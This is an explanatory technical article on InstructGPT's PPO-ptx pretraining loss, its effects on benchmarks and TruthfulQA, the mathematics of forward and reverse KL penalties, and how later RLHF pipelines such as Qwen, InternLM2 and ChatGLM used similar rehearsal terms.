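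These comparisons show the value of the whole training process. Judging the pretraining term alone requires comparing PPO-ptx with plain PPO, which the researchers did indirectly by measuring how often each model beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They found no large difference, though PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 instead of for an instruction-following model.

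According to the paper's introduction, PPO-ptx reduces the regressions "without compromising labeler preference scores". In its announcement, OpenAI says more cautiously that the mix "roughly maintains" performance on preferences and safety. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. If each win rate has a margin of error of 4 points, the difference between two independent win rates has a margin of nearly 6, so a real loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

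The preference test was also unlikely to detect a benefit. Of the customer prompts that contractors sorted by type, only 2.6 percent were questions about a given text and 1.9 percent were requests to extract information, so a model could get much better at reading comprehension with little effect on its win rate. Human preference and the benchmarks measured largely different things, and a developer who cared only about preference had no strong reason to add the pretraining term.

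### Fewer true answers on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" In the basic version, the prompt also contains six other questions with answers. The fractions of true answers, as judged by models trained for the purpose, were:

| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.297 |
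| 6 billion | 0.220 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| 175 billion | 0.284 | 0.755 | 0.712 |

The pretraining term eliminated PPO's entire gain in the smallest model and lowered the largest model's score by about 4 points. Ouyang and colleagues also used two prompts that told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. With both prompts, PPO-ptx gave fewer true answers than plain PPO at every model size. When the prompt combined this instruction with the six examples, the largest model's share of true answers was 0.944 with plain PPO and 0.610 with PPO-ptx.

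A high truthfulness score can be misleading, because a model that declines to answer has not said anything false. With the instruction alone, the 6-billion-parameter PPO model gave true answers 93 percent of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 19 percent of the time. PPO-ptx raised the second figure to 35 percent, but across the three prompts and three model sizes, it gave fewer such answers than PPO in seven of nine comparisons.

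The automatic judges are a bigger problem. In their acknowledgments, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the judges overstated the PPO models' gains. The preprint's introduction says that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while the conference version says only "more often". The gap between 0.546 and 0.297 may therefore be partly an artifact of the judges.

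Human evaluation supports the direction of the result for the smallest model. Evaluators rated the PPO models modestly but significantly more truthful and informative than GPT-3, except for the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

Web text is full of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about, so training on more of it could plausibly bring them back. Ouyang and colleagues warned more generally that mixing in pretraining data may make undesirable behaviors more likely if the data contains them. They suggested filtering toxic content out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions to it.

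The pretraining term did not consistently raise toxicity scores. The researchers had models complete sentences and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. When the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive language, the term raised the 6-billion-parameter model's toxicity from 0.382 to 0.512 but lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's from 0.427 to 0.400. When the prompt asked for respectful language, the term again raised the 6-billion-parameter model's toxicity and slightly lowered it at the other two sizes.

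### How well the design supports the conclusions

Ouyang and colleagues chose γ using SQuADv2 and DROP, then reported the recovery on the same two benchmarks, which tends to flatter the result. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain the few-shot recovery, though, because benchmarks that played no part in the reported sweep mostly show the same pattern. On QuAC, which asks a series of questions about a paragraph, plain PPO lowered the largest model's few-shot F1 from 45.38 to 36.00, and PPO-ptx raised it to 46.99. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell from 79.8 to 65.4 percent with plain PPO and returned to 78.8 percent with PPO-ptx, but these figures are rough because the test has only 104 questions. On translation, PPO-ptx recovered about three quarters of the loss.

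PPO did not start from the SFT model in the benchmark table, so the SFT and PPO columns are not successive stages of one training run. The SFT model in the table had trained for 16 epochs on the demonstrations alone, while PPO's starting model had trained for only two epochs on the 10 percent mix.

The difference can reverse the apparent effect of PPO. At 1.3 billion parameters, the SFT model scored 46.62 on few-shot SQuADv2 and the PPO model scored 48.11, which looks like a small improvement. But in the 512,000-episode experiment, the model of this size started above GPT-3's score of 58.86, so plain PPO had probably lowered its score by more than 10 points. Ouyang and colleagues do not list the starting models' scores, so the table does not show how much of the 175-billion-parameter model's decline in performance came from supervised fine-tuning and how much from PPO.

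The comparison between PPO and PPO-ptx is much cleaner, because both started from the same model and used the same reward model and prompts. Still, the pretraining term may not have been the only difference. The researchers trained at several learning rates and picked the final models by human ratings, so PPO and PPO-ptx may have used different rates. They also tuned the batch size for PPO-ptx, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and plain PPO might have done better with a different batch size.

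Such details are unlikely to explain an 18-point gain on SQuADv2 and a 10-point gain in BLEU. A more serious alternative explanation is that the policy's reward rose more slowly under Adam. But a KL coefficient of 2.0 also held the reward down, and the benchmarks did not fully recover. Training on the text itself therefore probably accounts for much of the gains, at least in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

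The experiments do not show that the text had to come from GPT-3's own pretraining data. The researchers compared the pretraining term with a stronger KL penalty, but not with the same loss on other text, such as an encyclopedia or a public set of instructions and replies. They also did not claim that the pretraining term removed every regression. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, later described the regressions as "mostly but not entirely mitigated". That fits the few-shot results for the largest model but overstates the improvement in the smaller models' zero-shot results.

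## Why training on data can preserve what a KL penalty loses

In the InstructGPT experiments, training on pretraining text restored benchmark scores that even a hundredfold increase in the KL penalty did not. The two methods are related, because raising the log-likelihood of text also lowers a KL divergence. They differ in the contexts on which they compare distributions and in the direction of the divergence.

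### Log-likelihood training as a KL divergence

Let D be the distribution that the pretraining passages come from. By the definition of KL divergence,

$$\text{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi) = \underset{z\sim D}{\mathbb{E}}\big[\log D(z) - \log \pi(z)\big] = -H(D) - \underset{z\sim D}{\mathbb{E}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

H(D) is the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and does not depend on the model. Raising the average log-likelihood therefore lowers KL(D ‖ π) by exactly the same amount, for any corpus and any model. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* gives the same derivation for supervised fine-tuning, with demonstrations in place of documents.

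The PPO penalty is based on KL(π ‖ π_ref), which has the trained model in the first position.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions it compares. The forward divergence averages over the data, and the reverse divergence averages over the model's own samples.

So there are two differences between the terms. The pretraining term compares distributions on documents, while the penalty compares them only on the model's replies to customers' prompts. And one is a forward divergence and the other a reverse one. (The targets also differ, since D is a body of text and π_ref is a model. For GPT-3 and its own pretraining data this may not matter much, because GPT-3 had already learned to imitate D.)

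### Direction, in a two-word example

Suppose that only two words can follow some context, and that D and the reference model both give each word a probability of 0.5. The two divergences then differ only in direction. Reinforcement learning now pushes the model toward the first word. The table gives both divergences in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The "pull" is how fast each divergence changes with the log-odds between the two words, which the network's output layer sets directly.

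| Model's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward pull | Reverse pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.007 |

At 0.99/0.01, for example, the forward divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} = -0.34 + 1.96 \approx 1.61$$

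If two words each have probability 0.5 in the original distribution, the forward divergence weights the second word by 0.5 however rarely the model would write it, so the divergence has no upper limit. The reverse divergence weights that word by the model's own probability for it, which shrinks toward zero, and the total can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69.

The last column matters more for training. The reverse KL penalty opposes drift most strongly when the drift is moderate, and only weakly once the word's probability is close to zero.

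Sampling further weakens the KL penalty, because PPO estimates it from replies the model writes. Suppose two words are equally likely in the pretraining data, but the model now gives the second a probability of 0.01 and so writes it about once in a hundred tries. If a batch contains only the first word, every sample gets the same penalty, the value model learns to predict it, and the advantages are near zero. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about rewards: a model that no longer samples any successful answer to a question cannot relearn one from its own attempts. A pretraining corpus still supplies the second word half the time, however rarely the model writes it.

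It takes surprisingly little reward to cause this much drift. As Lambert shows, the best possible policy under the usual penalty multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reply that scores 0.1 higher than another gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, in its odds. Two equally likely replies would end up at 0.993 and 0.007. Yet a score difference of 0.1 means that a contractor would prefer the better reply only about 52.5 percent of the time. (The formula assumes a model that can represent any distribution and a training run that reaches the optimum, and real runs stop well short of that.)

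Reverse KL penalizes the model more than forward KL does when it starts producing text that was unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives an odd phrase a probability of 0.01, the reward model scores it too highly, and training raises its probability to 0.5. The reverse KL is then 1.61 and the forward KL is 0.64. This fits InstructGPT's need for both terms, since the KL penalty discourages strange replies and training on pretraining text discourages the loss of ordinary ones.

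But using a forward divergence does not by itself prevent forgetting, because it preserves only the behavior that appears in its data. Ordinary fine-tuning on a new task also minimizes a forward divergence, and it can cause severe forgetting. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove this for a model that mixes an old behavior, with weight w, and a new one. If the training data show only the new behavior, the optimal w is 0, even when the model already represents the old behavior perfectly. If a fraction λ of the data shows the old behavior, the optimal w is λ. In their analysis, reverse KL also keeps the old behavior if the target distribution includes it.

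A toy experiment in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also suggests that the direction of the KL divergence alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets. The forward KL version trained only on the new task. When the model could represent just one peak, it lost 0.64 of its old performance with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL, for the same gain on the new task. When the model could represent several peaks, it forgot less with reverse KL.

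### Documents and customer prompts

While the model is still close to its reference, the direction of the KL divergence hardly matters, as the first row of the table shows. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *CFA*: near the reference, any smooth divergence reduces to a quadratic form in the change in probabilities, and this form is the same for forward and reverse KL. The two InstructGPT terms therefore differ mainly in the text they are computed on, but only while the model stays near the reference. In real training runs of 600 steps, Kumar and colleagues found that the model left the region where their approximation was reliable within about 120 steps.

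The KL penalty in PPO depends only on replies to customers' prompts. A model could match the reference on all of those replies, and so have a penalty of zero, yet still behave differently when given a page of worked reading-comprehension examples. Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and tried GPT-3 as the reference, but kept the same prompts. If the damage occurred in other contexts, neither change addressed it directly.

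Kumar and colleagues tested a penalty on inputs other than the training prompts. They trained vision-language models on one task at a time, such as navigation, and measured performance on ten other benchmarks. Their method records the frozen reference model's predictions on a fixed set of sequences, each made of 2,048 random tokens, then penalizes the trained model for predicting differently on them. Across nine combinations of task and model size, the score on the worst-hit benchmark fell by between 0.1 and 9.1 percent. With an ordinary KL penalty on the training prompts, the largest fall was 36 percent.

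This is good evidence that the location matters, but the comparison also changes the type of penalty. The new penalty compares the average embeddings (the model's vectors for tokens) of the two sets of predictions, and in at least one setting it worked better than KL on the same inputs.

A KL penalty on the training prompts can also protect behavior elsewhere. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a model learned to write paths between pairs of points, then had reinforcement learning on a different selection of pairs. Without a KL penalty, the model kept forgetting pairs that it had learned earlier and no longer practiced. The penalty reduced this forgetting but slowed the learning of new pairs. The practiced and unpracticed pairs were the same kind of problem, so protection could spread easily from one to the other. Customers' requests and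 few-shot reading tests are less alike, but *RL's Razor* (2025) found that divergence measured on the new task alone predicts forgetting on other tasks.

### Why shared weights matter

Forgetting happens because old and new skills share parameters, and training on pretraining documents can counteract it only because they do. If a language model were instead an enormous table with one row of next-token probabilities for every possible context, training on customers' prompts would change only the rows for those prompts and the replies to them. The rows for documents would stay as pretraining left them, so the model would forget nothing, and extra training on documents would not improve its replies.

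*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that reinforcement learning in principle avoids this kind of forgetting in such tabular cases. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove a related result for two behaviors with non-overlapping outputs and separate parameters. The gradient on the old behavior's parameters is exactly zero if the model already has that behavior right and the weight on each behavior stays fixed.

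In a real network, an update that improves a reply can also change a prediction about an encyclopedia article. If pretraining left the model near a minimum of its loss on documents, a change Δ in the weights raises that loss by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

where H is the curvature, which gives how sharply the loss rises in each direction. The pretraining term then pulls the weights back with a force of γHΔ. It starts near zero, grows as the model drifts, and is weak in directions that make little difference to documents. Reinforcement learning remains fairly free to move in those directions. In the lookup table, the rows that change have no curvature on documents, so the force is zero.

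This explains how training on documents can preserve document prediction, but not how it can preserve reading comprehension, since hardly any of the random passages will look like SQuADv2 questions. Kumar and colleagues give a condition under which rehearsing some inputs also preserves a different skill. For each direction that training moves in, they divide the curvature for the skill by the curvature for the rehearsed inputs, and they call the largest ratio κ. If the model's divergence from the reference on the rehearsed inputs is ε, its divergence on the skill is at most about κε. If κ is infinite, training can damage the skill without any visible effect on the rehearsed inputs.

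The theorem covers penalties toward a reference model and does not determine how large κ is for web text and reading comprehension. κ may well be modest because web text is so varied. For InstructGPT this is conjecture, though the benchmark recovery is consistent with it.

The conjecture is more plausible because random tokens protected several skills despite resembling none of them. In a smaller test, Kumar and colleagues trained a three-layer network to recognize items of clothing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it whether handwritten digits were odd or even. Accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7 to 16.7 percent. Rehearsing real clothing images kept it at 86.6 percent, and penalizing changes in the network's outputs on random inputs kept it at 86.4 percent. The best of twelve methods that altered the optimizer or limited how far the weights moved kept only about half.

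Shared weights also limit how much forgetting can be prevented, because the network needs room for both what it has learned and what it is learning. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models mainly on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had seen 17,000 could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

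### Rehearsing documents and rehearsing replies

Marek and colleagues also tested which text to rehearse. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but the extra loss had the same form as the pretraining term.

The old model can write the training text. The log-likelihood loss on this text then has the same gradient, on average, as the forward divergence from the old model to the new one. This follows from the identity at the start of this section, with the old model in place of D. The average gradient is zero at the start of training because the two models are identical.

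Rehearsal can worsen forgetting when the documents come from somewhere other than the model's own pretraining data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they rehearsed either a substitute corpus, made for the OLMo 3 models, or text that Llama wrote when given only the marker that begins a text. A KL penalty against the original model nearly eliminated forgetting with both kinds of text, but the plain log-likelihood loss on the substitute corpus caused more forgetting than no rehearsal.

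One suggested explanation is that the log-likelihood loss forces the model to learn an unfamiliar distribution, while the KL penalty only keeps its predictions close to the old ones. This is why random tokens can work as inputs for a KL penalty but would be useless for log-likelihood training, which would teach the model to write random tokens. The same problem could affect anyone who uses PPO-ptx without the original pretraining data. OpenAI had GPT-3's pretraining data, so it largely avoided this.

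Even with suitable text, the log-likelihood loss is noisier than a KL penalty. Its only target at each position is the token that came next in the text, while a KL penalty can use the reference model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. In a 205-million-parameter model trained on general web text and then on mathematics, KL gave the least forgetting, and the log-likelihood loss gave only slightly more.

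Rehearsal data can be either documents or replies, regardless of who wrote it. Training on documents gives the model practice in continuing articles, code and lists, while training on replies gives it practice in answering requests. PPO-ptx used documents, which may be why it helped most with few-shot prompts. Replies might protect zero-shot answers better, but using them also requires choosing which prompts they should answer.

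### Competition with the reward

A supervised term that uses the same prompts as reinforcement learning competes with it directly, even in the lookup table, where both would change the same rows. If the reward favors a new answer and the supervised data contain the old one, no weights can fully satisfy both.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an exact result for the case where a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model is right with probability q. With any positive KL penalty on the prompts being rewarded, forward or reverse, the best achievable policy still makes mistakes. For q = 0.5 and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the paper's formulas imply that the best policy is right 95.2 percent of the time under forward KL and 99.995 percent under reverse KL. Forward KL's resistance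 to losing answers the reference model gives, normally a strength, is a weakness here because it applies to wrong answers as much as to right ones.

Its experiments show the other side. The researchers took Qwen3 models trained on mathematics, gave them reinforcement learning on general chat, and compared penalties within one training setup. On their scale for mathematics, 100 means no loss of skill and 0 means as much loss as with no penalty:

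| Model size | Forward KL: mathematics | Reverse KL: mathematics | Forward KL: chat | Reverse KL: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 71 | 68 | 93 | 85 |
| 1.7 billion | 73 | 26 | 98 | 102 |
| 4 billion | 45 | −340 | 102 | 78 |

A chat score of 100 is the gain without any penalty. Forward KL preserved more mathematical ability at every model size and reduced the chat gain only slightly. With reverse KL, the largest model's score of −340 is a far greater loss than with no penalty, so that run may have failed for some other reason.

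Li and colleagues avoid much of the conflict by dividing up the questions. Before training, they find the questions that the initial model almost always answers correctly and store one correct answer to each. They apply forward KL to these answers and train on the harder questions with no KL term. They compare their method to InstructGPT's, although theirs rehearses replies instead of documents. In their experiments, models trained with reverse KL or no KL term could still solve only about 85 percent of the problems they had solved before training.

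In PPO-ptx, the pretraining term competes less directly with the reward than a KL penalty does, because the pretraining passages contain no customer prompts. The two terms conflict mainly through shared weights, and a large network may have many ways to raise the reward that barely affect its predictions on those passages. That would explain how InstructGPT recovered its benchmark scores with little change in human ratings, but nobody on the project tested this directly.

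### Unwanted habits and better-placed penalties

The same mechanism also preserves things developers want to remove, such as the misconceptions that may have lowered InstructGPT's truthfulness. A forward divergence from web text penalizes the model for giving a common misconception a very low probability. Filtering the text would change D, and therefore what the term preserves.

Penalties toward a reference model have a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues point out that their method, like every method of this kind, preserves the reference model's behavior whether or not that behavior was safe. The reference can at least be a model that has already had some alignment training. A penalty toward the supervised fine-tuned model, computed on documents, would preserve that model's improvements along with its skills, whereas log-likelihood training pulls the model toward imitating the documents'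 authors.

Neither a KL penalty nor a loss on data guarantees good behavior in rare cases. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and a model trained to imitate that person gives it a probability of 0.005. The imitation is nearly perfect by forward KL divergence, which is about 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the imitator incurs no KL penalty, yet its reverse KL divergence from the person is infinite. More log-likelihood training on the person's behavior would barely help, since it could lower the loss by only about 0.005 nats.

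The InstructGPT comparison also leaves open whether log-likelihood training was necessary. It compared a forward divergence on documents with a reverse divergence on customers' prompts, so both the text and the direction of the divergence changed. Testing a KL penalty on documents, in either direction, would have helped to separate their effects. Later results from Kumar and colleagues and from Marek and colleagues suggest that such a penalty could have protected benchmark scores about as well, though it would have required running the reference model on the documents or storing its predictions.

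## Coefficients and data choices in later PPO pipelines

In 2023 and 2024, several Chinese research groups described PPO pipelines with an extra loss like InstructGPT's, but they used very different amounts and kinds of text for it. Few published measurements of its effect, so their settings are better evidence of what practitioners believed than of what works.

### Qwen: code and mathematics needed the extra loss

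In *Qwen Technical Report*, the first report on Alibaba's Qwen language models, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) cover versions with up to 14 billion parameters. Their PPO stage is much like InstructGPT's, but its KL coefficient is 0.04 instead of InstructGPT's 0.02. They added the pretraining term to reduce the alignment tax. They describe what they learned from trying it, but don't give its coefficient or the exact amount of pretraining text.

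With their reward model, the KL penalty alone was enough to counter the alignment tax on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, but not on code and mathematics. This is nearly the opposite of the InstructGPT result, where reading comprehension scores fell sharply and even a much stronger KL penalty never fully restored them.

The two results may not conflict. Bai and colleagues limit their claim to "this specific reward model", and a different one might have pushed the model further from its starting point. They had also included instruction data in Qwen's pretraining, so the model had been trained to answer requests before reinforcement learning began. The type of test also matters. InstructGPT lost points on tests that compare an answer's wording with a reference, while a multiple-choice test would not detect a change of style. The Qwen report does not name the reading tests behind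 its claim.

Nor does it explain why code and mathematics were harder to protect. One possible reason is that a single wrong token can ruin a program or a calculation. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and each is acceptable with probability 0.999. The whole solution is then right 82 percent of the time. If the probability per token slips to 0.998, that falls to 67 percent, while an answer of one token would hardly change. (These numbers are invented.)

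In Qwen's PPO training, too large a coefficient hindered learning from the reward model and eventually made alignment worse, while too small a coefficient barely reduced the alignment tax. InstructGPT's sweep had shown the same trade-off between benchmark scores and reward, although labelers' ratings hardly changed. Qwen gave no figures, so the width of the useful range is unknown.

Bai and colleagues' firmest claim is that the pretraining data had to be much larger than the PPO data for the pretraining loss term to work. They evidently ran experiments on this, but their benchmark table has one row per chat model size, so it doesn't compare runs with and without the term.

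### InternLM2: half as much pretraining data as PPO data

In the PPO training of InternLM2, a family of models with up to 20 billion parameters, Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners set the pretraining coefficient to 0.5 and the KL coefficient to 0.01. They used about half as much pretraining data as PPO data (Cai, Cao and colleagues, *InternLM2 Technical Report*, 2024).

InternLM2's PPO stage used about 200,000 prompts over about 400 iterations, or about 500 per iteration, close to InstructGPT's 512. If "half" refers to the number of examples, each iteration included about 250 pretraining passages, compared with 4,096 for InstructGPT. That would be one passage for every two episodes. Ouyang and colleagues had found that the loss on pretraining text often rose even with four passages per episode.

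Part of the gap may come from the units, since the InternLM2 report doesn't specify whether "half" counts examples or tokens. To preserve the model's ability to handle long inputs, the team kept long pretraining documents in the mix during reinforcement learning, including text from books and code repositories joined into sequences of 32,000 tokens. InstructGPT's passages had at most about 2,000 tokens. One 32,000-token sequence for every two prompts is 16,000 tokens per prompt, the same as eight 2,000-token passages. So if "half" counts examples and nearly all of them were long, the two teams used similar amounts of text. If it counts tokens, InternLM2 used far less.

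A smaller sample of pretraining text also matters less when the pretraining loss has a lower weight. Using a sixteenth as many passages makes the random error in the pretraining gradient four times as large. Cutting the weight to a quarter cancels this increase, but it also makes the pull toward the pretraining text a quarter as strong. It is unknown whether InternLM2's coefficient of 0.5 was effectively a lower weight than InstructGPT's 27.8, because a coefficient's effect depends on how the codebase scales its losses.

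InternLM2 may also have needed less protection, since its supervised fine-tuning may have left less for PPO to change. That fine-tuning used 10 million instruction examples, including mathematics and code, while InstructGPT's used roughly 13,000 prompts.

All of this assumes that half was enough, and the InternLM2 report gives little reason to think so. Cai and colleagues tested how to initialize the value model and how to build the reward model, but they took the pretraining term from InstructGPT as a precaution against forgetting. Qwen's team says it saw a need for more data, whereas InternLM2's team simply used less. Qwen's statement is therefore stronger evidence about how much data is needed, even without numbers.

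The InternLM2 team also released its models from before and after RLHF. Comparing their benchmark scores measures the effect of the whole RLHF stage, but it can't isolate the effect of the pretraining term.

### PPO-max: a comparison on exam questions

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, by researchers at Fudan University and ByteDance, directly compares PPO with and without the pretraining term. The researchers tried many implementation details of PPO on models with 7 billion parameters and called the best combination PPO-max. They checked for lost abilities using few-shot prompts on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects. PPO lowered the supervised model's score, and adding pretraining data made the decline smaller.

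The description of PPO-max lists the pretraining loss as a component, but the C-Eval chart has separate bars for PPO-max and PPO-ptx. The PPO-max model in the chart was presumably trained without the loss, since the comparison would otherwise make no sense. The text gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and refers readers to the released code for detailed settings.

Still, the result adds to InstructGPT's, because scores on a multiple-choice exam with worked examples depend less on style than SQuADv2 scores do. A drop is therefore more likely to mean that the model lost knowledge or reasoning ability. But this is only one exam in one language, and the paper lists its narrow use of benchmarks as a limitation.

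They also found the KL penalty critical for stable training, and noted that Anthropic had used a coefficient of only 0.001 and seen no significant effect. With a coefficient of 0.05, their model's replies improved a great deal while its measured divergence from the original stayed close to zero. The report does not give the divergence for the model they tested on C-Eval. If it was also close to zero, that model's lower score would be an example of damage that doesn't show up in a penalty computed on the training prompts.

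### Supervised replies in place of pretraining text

PPO-ptx needs the pretraining corpus, which many teams don't have because they start from an open model whose developer released the weights but not the data. For this reason, Safe RLHF, which trains a model for helpfulness while limiting a separate harmfulness score, used the Alpaca dataset instead.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, did the same in a follow-up to that method. They give the unavailability of the original pretraining data as their reason for computing the extra loss on supervised fine-tuning data. In the notation used so far, the objective gains

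$$\gamma \underset{(x,y)\sim S}{\mathbb{E}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where S is the set of prompts x with their demonstration replies y. This replaces InstructGPT's log π_φ(z).

Replacing pretraining data with supervised demonstrations changes what the added loss term protects. Supervised fine-tuning has already raised the likelihood of these demonstrations. If the model fits them well when PPO begins, the term has little effect until the model drifts away from them, and then it pulls the model back toward its behavior after fine-tuning. Abilities from pretraining benefit only if the demonstrations exercise them or if the protection extends to them through shared weights. There is also a new risk of conflict, because if the data contain a reply that the harmfulness model would penalize, the supervised loss works against the PPO loss by making that reply more likely.

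Pandit and colleagues used a coefficient of 16.0 for the supervised term. They kept Safe RLHF's main training setup but changed the harmfulness model and how its score enters the objective. Human evaluators preferred the new system's replies to Safe RLHF's, with win rates of 54 percent for helpfulness and 59 percent for harmlessness. Both systems train with the supervised term, so this comparison doesn't measure its effect. The researchers tried several weights for the harmfulness penalty, but they adopted the supervised term as part of the existing pipeline.

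Lack of access to pretraining data can't fully explain the shift to supervised data. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University pretrained ChatGLM themselves, on trillions of tokens, and still chose supervised data. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) lists four lessons from building the system, and one is that adding a next-token loss on the supervised data "can reduce capability shifting in RLHF training".

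Using supervised fine-tuning data for ChatGLM makes sense if the aim is to protect the product rather than the original language model. ChatGLM was already a public service when the paper was written, and its users relied on behavior it had learned from supervised fine-tuning. Web text would have preserved that behavior less directly.

The wording of the lesson suggests that Hou and colleagues saw a difference between runs, but they give no number for it. Their main result, an average of 15 percent more wins than the supervised model on Chinese alignment tasks, measures the whole pipeline.

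### Selective rehearsal: choosing which replies to replay

The pipelines described so far drew on a whole dataset, but Peng, Song and colleagues at Tencent (2023) selected particular examples in *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*. They had found that PPO made their model worse at requests the supervised model already handled well. GPT-4 compared the two models' replies on 1,704 examples from the supervised test data, which they called the forget set, and the PPO model's win rate against the supervised model fell significantly.

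Their method, selective rehearsal, prepares its data before PPO begins:

1. The initial model answers the PPO prompts.
2. A sentence-embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar prompts together.
3. Within each cluster, a scoring model ranks the replies, and only the top few stay in the rehearsal set.

The scoring model is a variant of the reward model that estimates how much better a reply is than the reward to expect for that prompt. Training then adds the log-likelihood loss on the rehearsal set to the PPO loss, with a coefficient of 0.01. (The text describes a negative log-likelihood, although the printed formula adds up the probabilities themselves, without logarithms.)

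Ranking replies within clusters keeps every kind of task in the set. Peng and colleagues found that their ordinary reward model scored code and question answering in noticeably different ranges, so choosing the best-scoring replies overall could have overrepresented a few kinds of task.

They rehearsed only the initial model's best-scoring replies, so the supervised loss pulled the model toward higher reward as well as back toward where it started. A random sample of replies would, on average, have pulled it only toward where it started. Their supervised term should therefore compete less with PPO than one trained on average replies. They suggest viewing the method as a stronger KL penalty on the most important examples, but this is only partly right because it leaves out the pull toward reward.

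Because the model generates its own rehearsal data, the method doesn't require a pretraining corpus or human demonstrations, but it can only rehearse skills that the PPO prompts call for. Peng and colleagues point out that examples could also come from other sources, such as a set of mathematics problems.

The selective rehearsal paper reports that rehearsal sustained performance on the kind of examples in the forget set, and it also studies the effect of the number of clusters. This makes selective rehearsal one of the better-tested choices of the period. However, the test was fairly mild. The 176-billion-parameter model was trained for 100 steps with a batch size of 256, which is at most about 25,600 episodes, a tenth of InstructGPT's run. InstructGPT's protection weakened as training went on, so a run this short may not show whether rehearsal keeps working. The forget set also came from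 the same source as the supervised data, so good results on it don't imply that the model kept its broader abilities.

### The published settings

In the table, "undisclosed" marks a number that the developers left out of their report, and a dash leaves the entry open.

| System | Data for the extra loss | Coefficient | Data ratio | KL coefficient | Reported effect of the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
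| InstructGPT (2022) | GPT-3's pretraining text | 27.8 | 8 passages per episode | 0.02 | Recovered most few-shot losses in the largest model |
| Qwen (2023) | Pretraining text | Undisclosed | Much more than the PPO data, exact figure undisclosed | 0.04 | Needed only for code and mathematics, no scores |
| PPO-max (2023) | Pretraining text | Left to the code | Left to the code | 0.05 in tests of the penalty | Smaller decline on C-Eval |
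| Selective rehearsal (2023) | The initial model's best-scoring replies | 0.01 | — | — | Sustained performance on supervised test examples |
| InternLM2 (2024) | Pretraining text, some of it very long | 0.5 | About half the PPO data | 0.01 | Adopted as a precaution |
| ChatGLM-RLHF (2024) | Supervised fine-tuning data | — | — | — | Less "capability shifting", no figure with the claim |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF (2025) | Supervised fine-tuning data | 16.0 | — | Not among the listed settings | Adopted from Safe RLHF |

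The coefficients of the extra loss range from 0.01 to 27.8, but much of that spread could be bookkeeping.

The KL coefficients are further apart than they look, because their effect depends on the scale of the reward. InternLM2's reward model keeps its scores between −5 and 5. At its KL coefficient of 0.01, a reply whose log-ratio to the reference model adds up to 15 loses 0.15 points, which is small on that scale. Qwen's coefficient would subtract 0.6 points from the same reply's reward, but Qwen's training normalizes its rewards, so a point may matter more or less there. Copying a row of the table is therefore of little use without the reward model behind it.

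The tests also used different baselines. The InstructGPT paper compared its models with GPT-3 before fine-tuning, while the tests of PPO-max and selective rehearsal used the supervised model as the baseline. A system could match the supervised model and still have lost a good deal of ability since pretraining.

### Support in training frameworks

Most people who train models with reinforcement learning use an existing framework, so its options and defaults matter more than any single paper. DeepSpeed-Chat offers the pretraining term as an option, and OpenDILab's trainer leaves it off by default.

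*OpenRLHF* (2024), which introduced another widely used framework of the same name, gives a PPO objective with only the reward and the KL penalty, without a pretraining or supervised loss term. That reflects how the developers understood the standard method, though the code may have options that the paper's formulas leave out.

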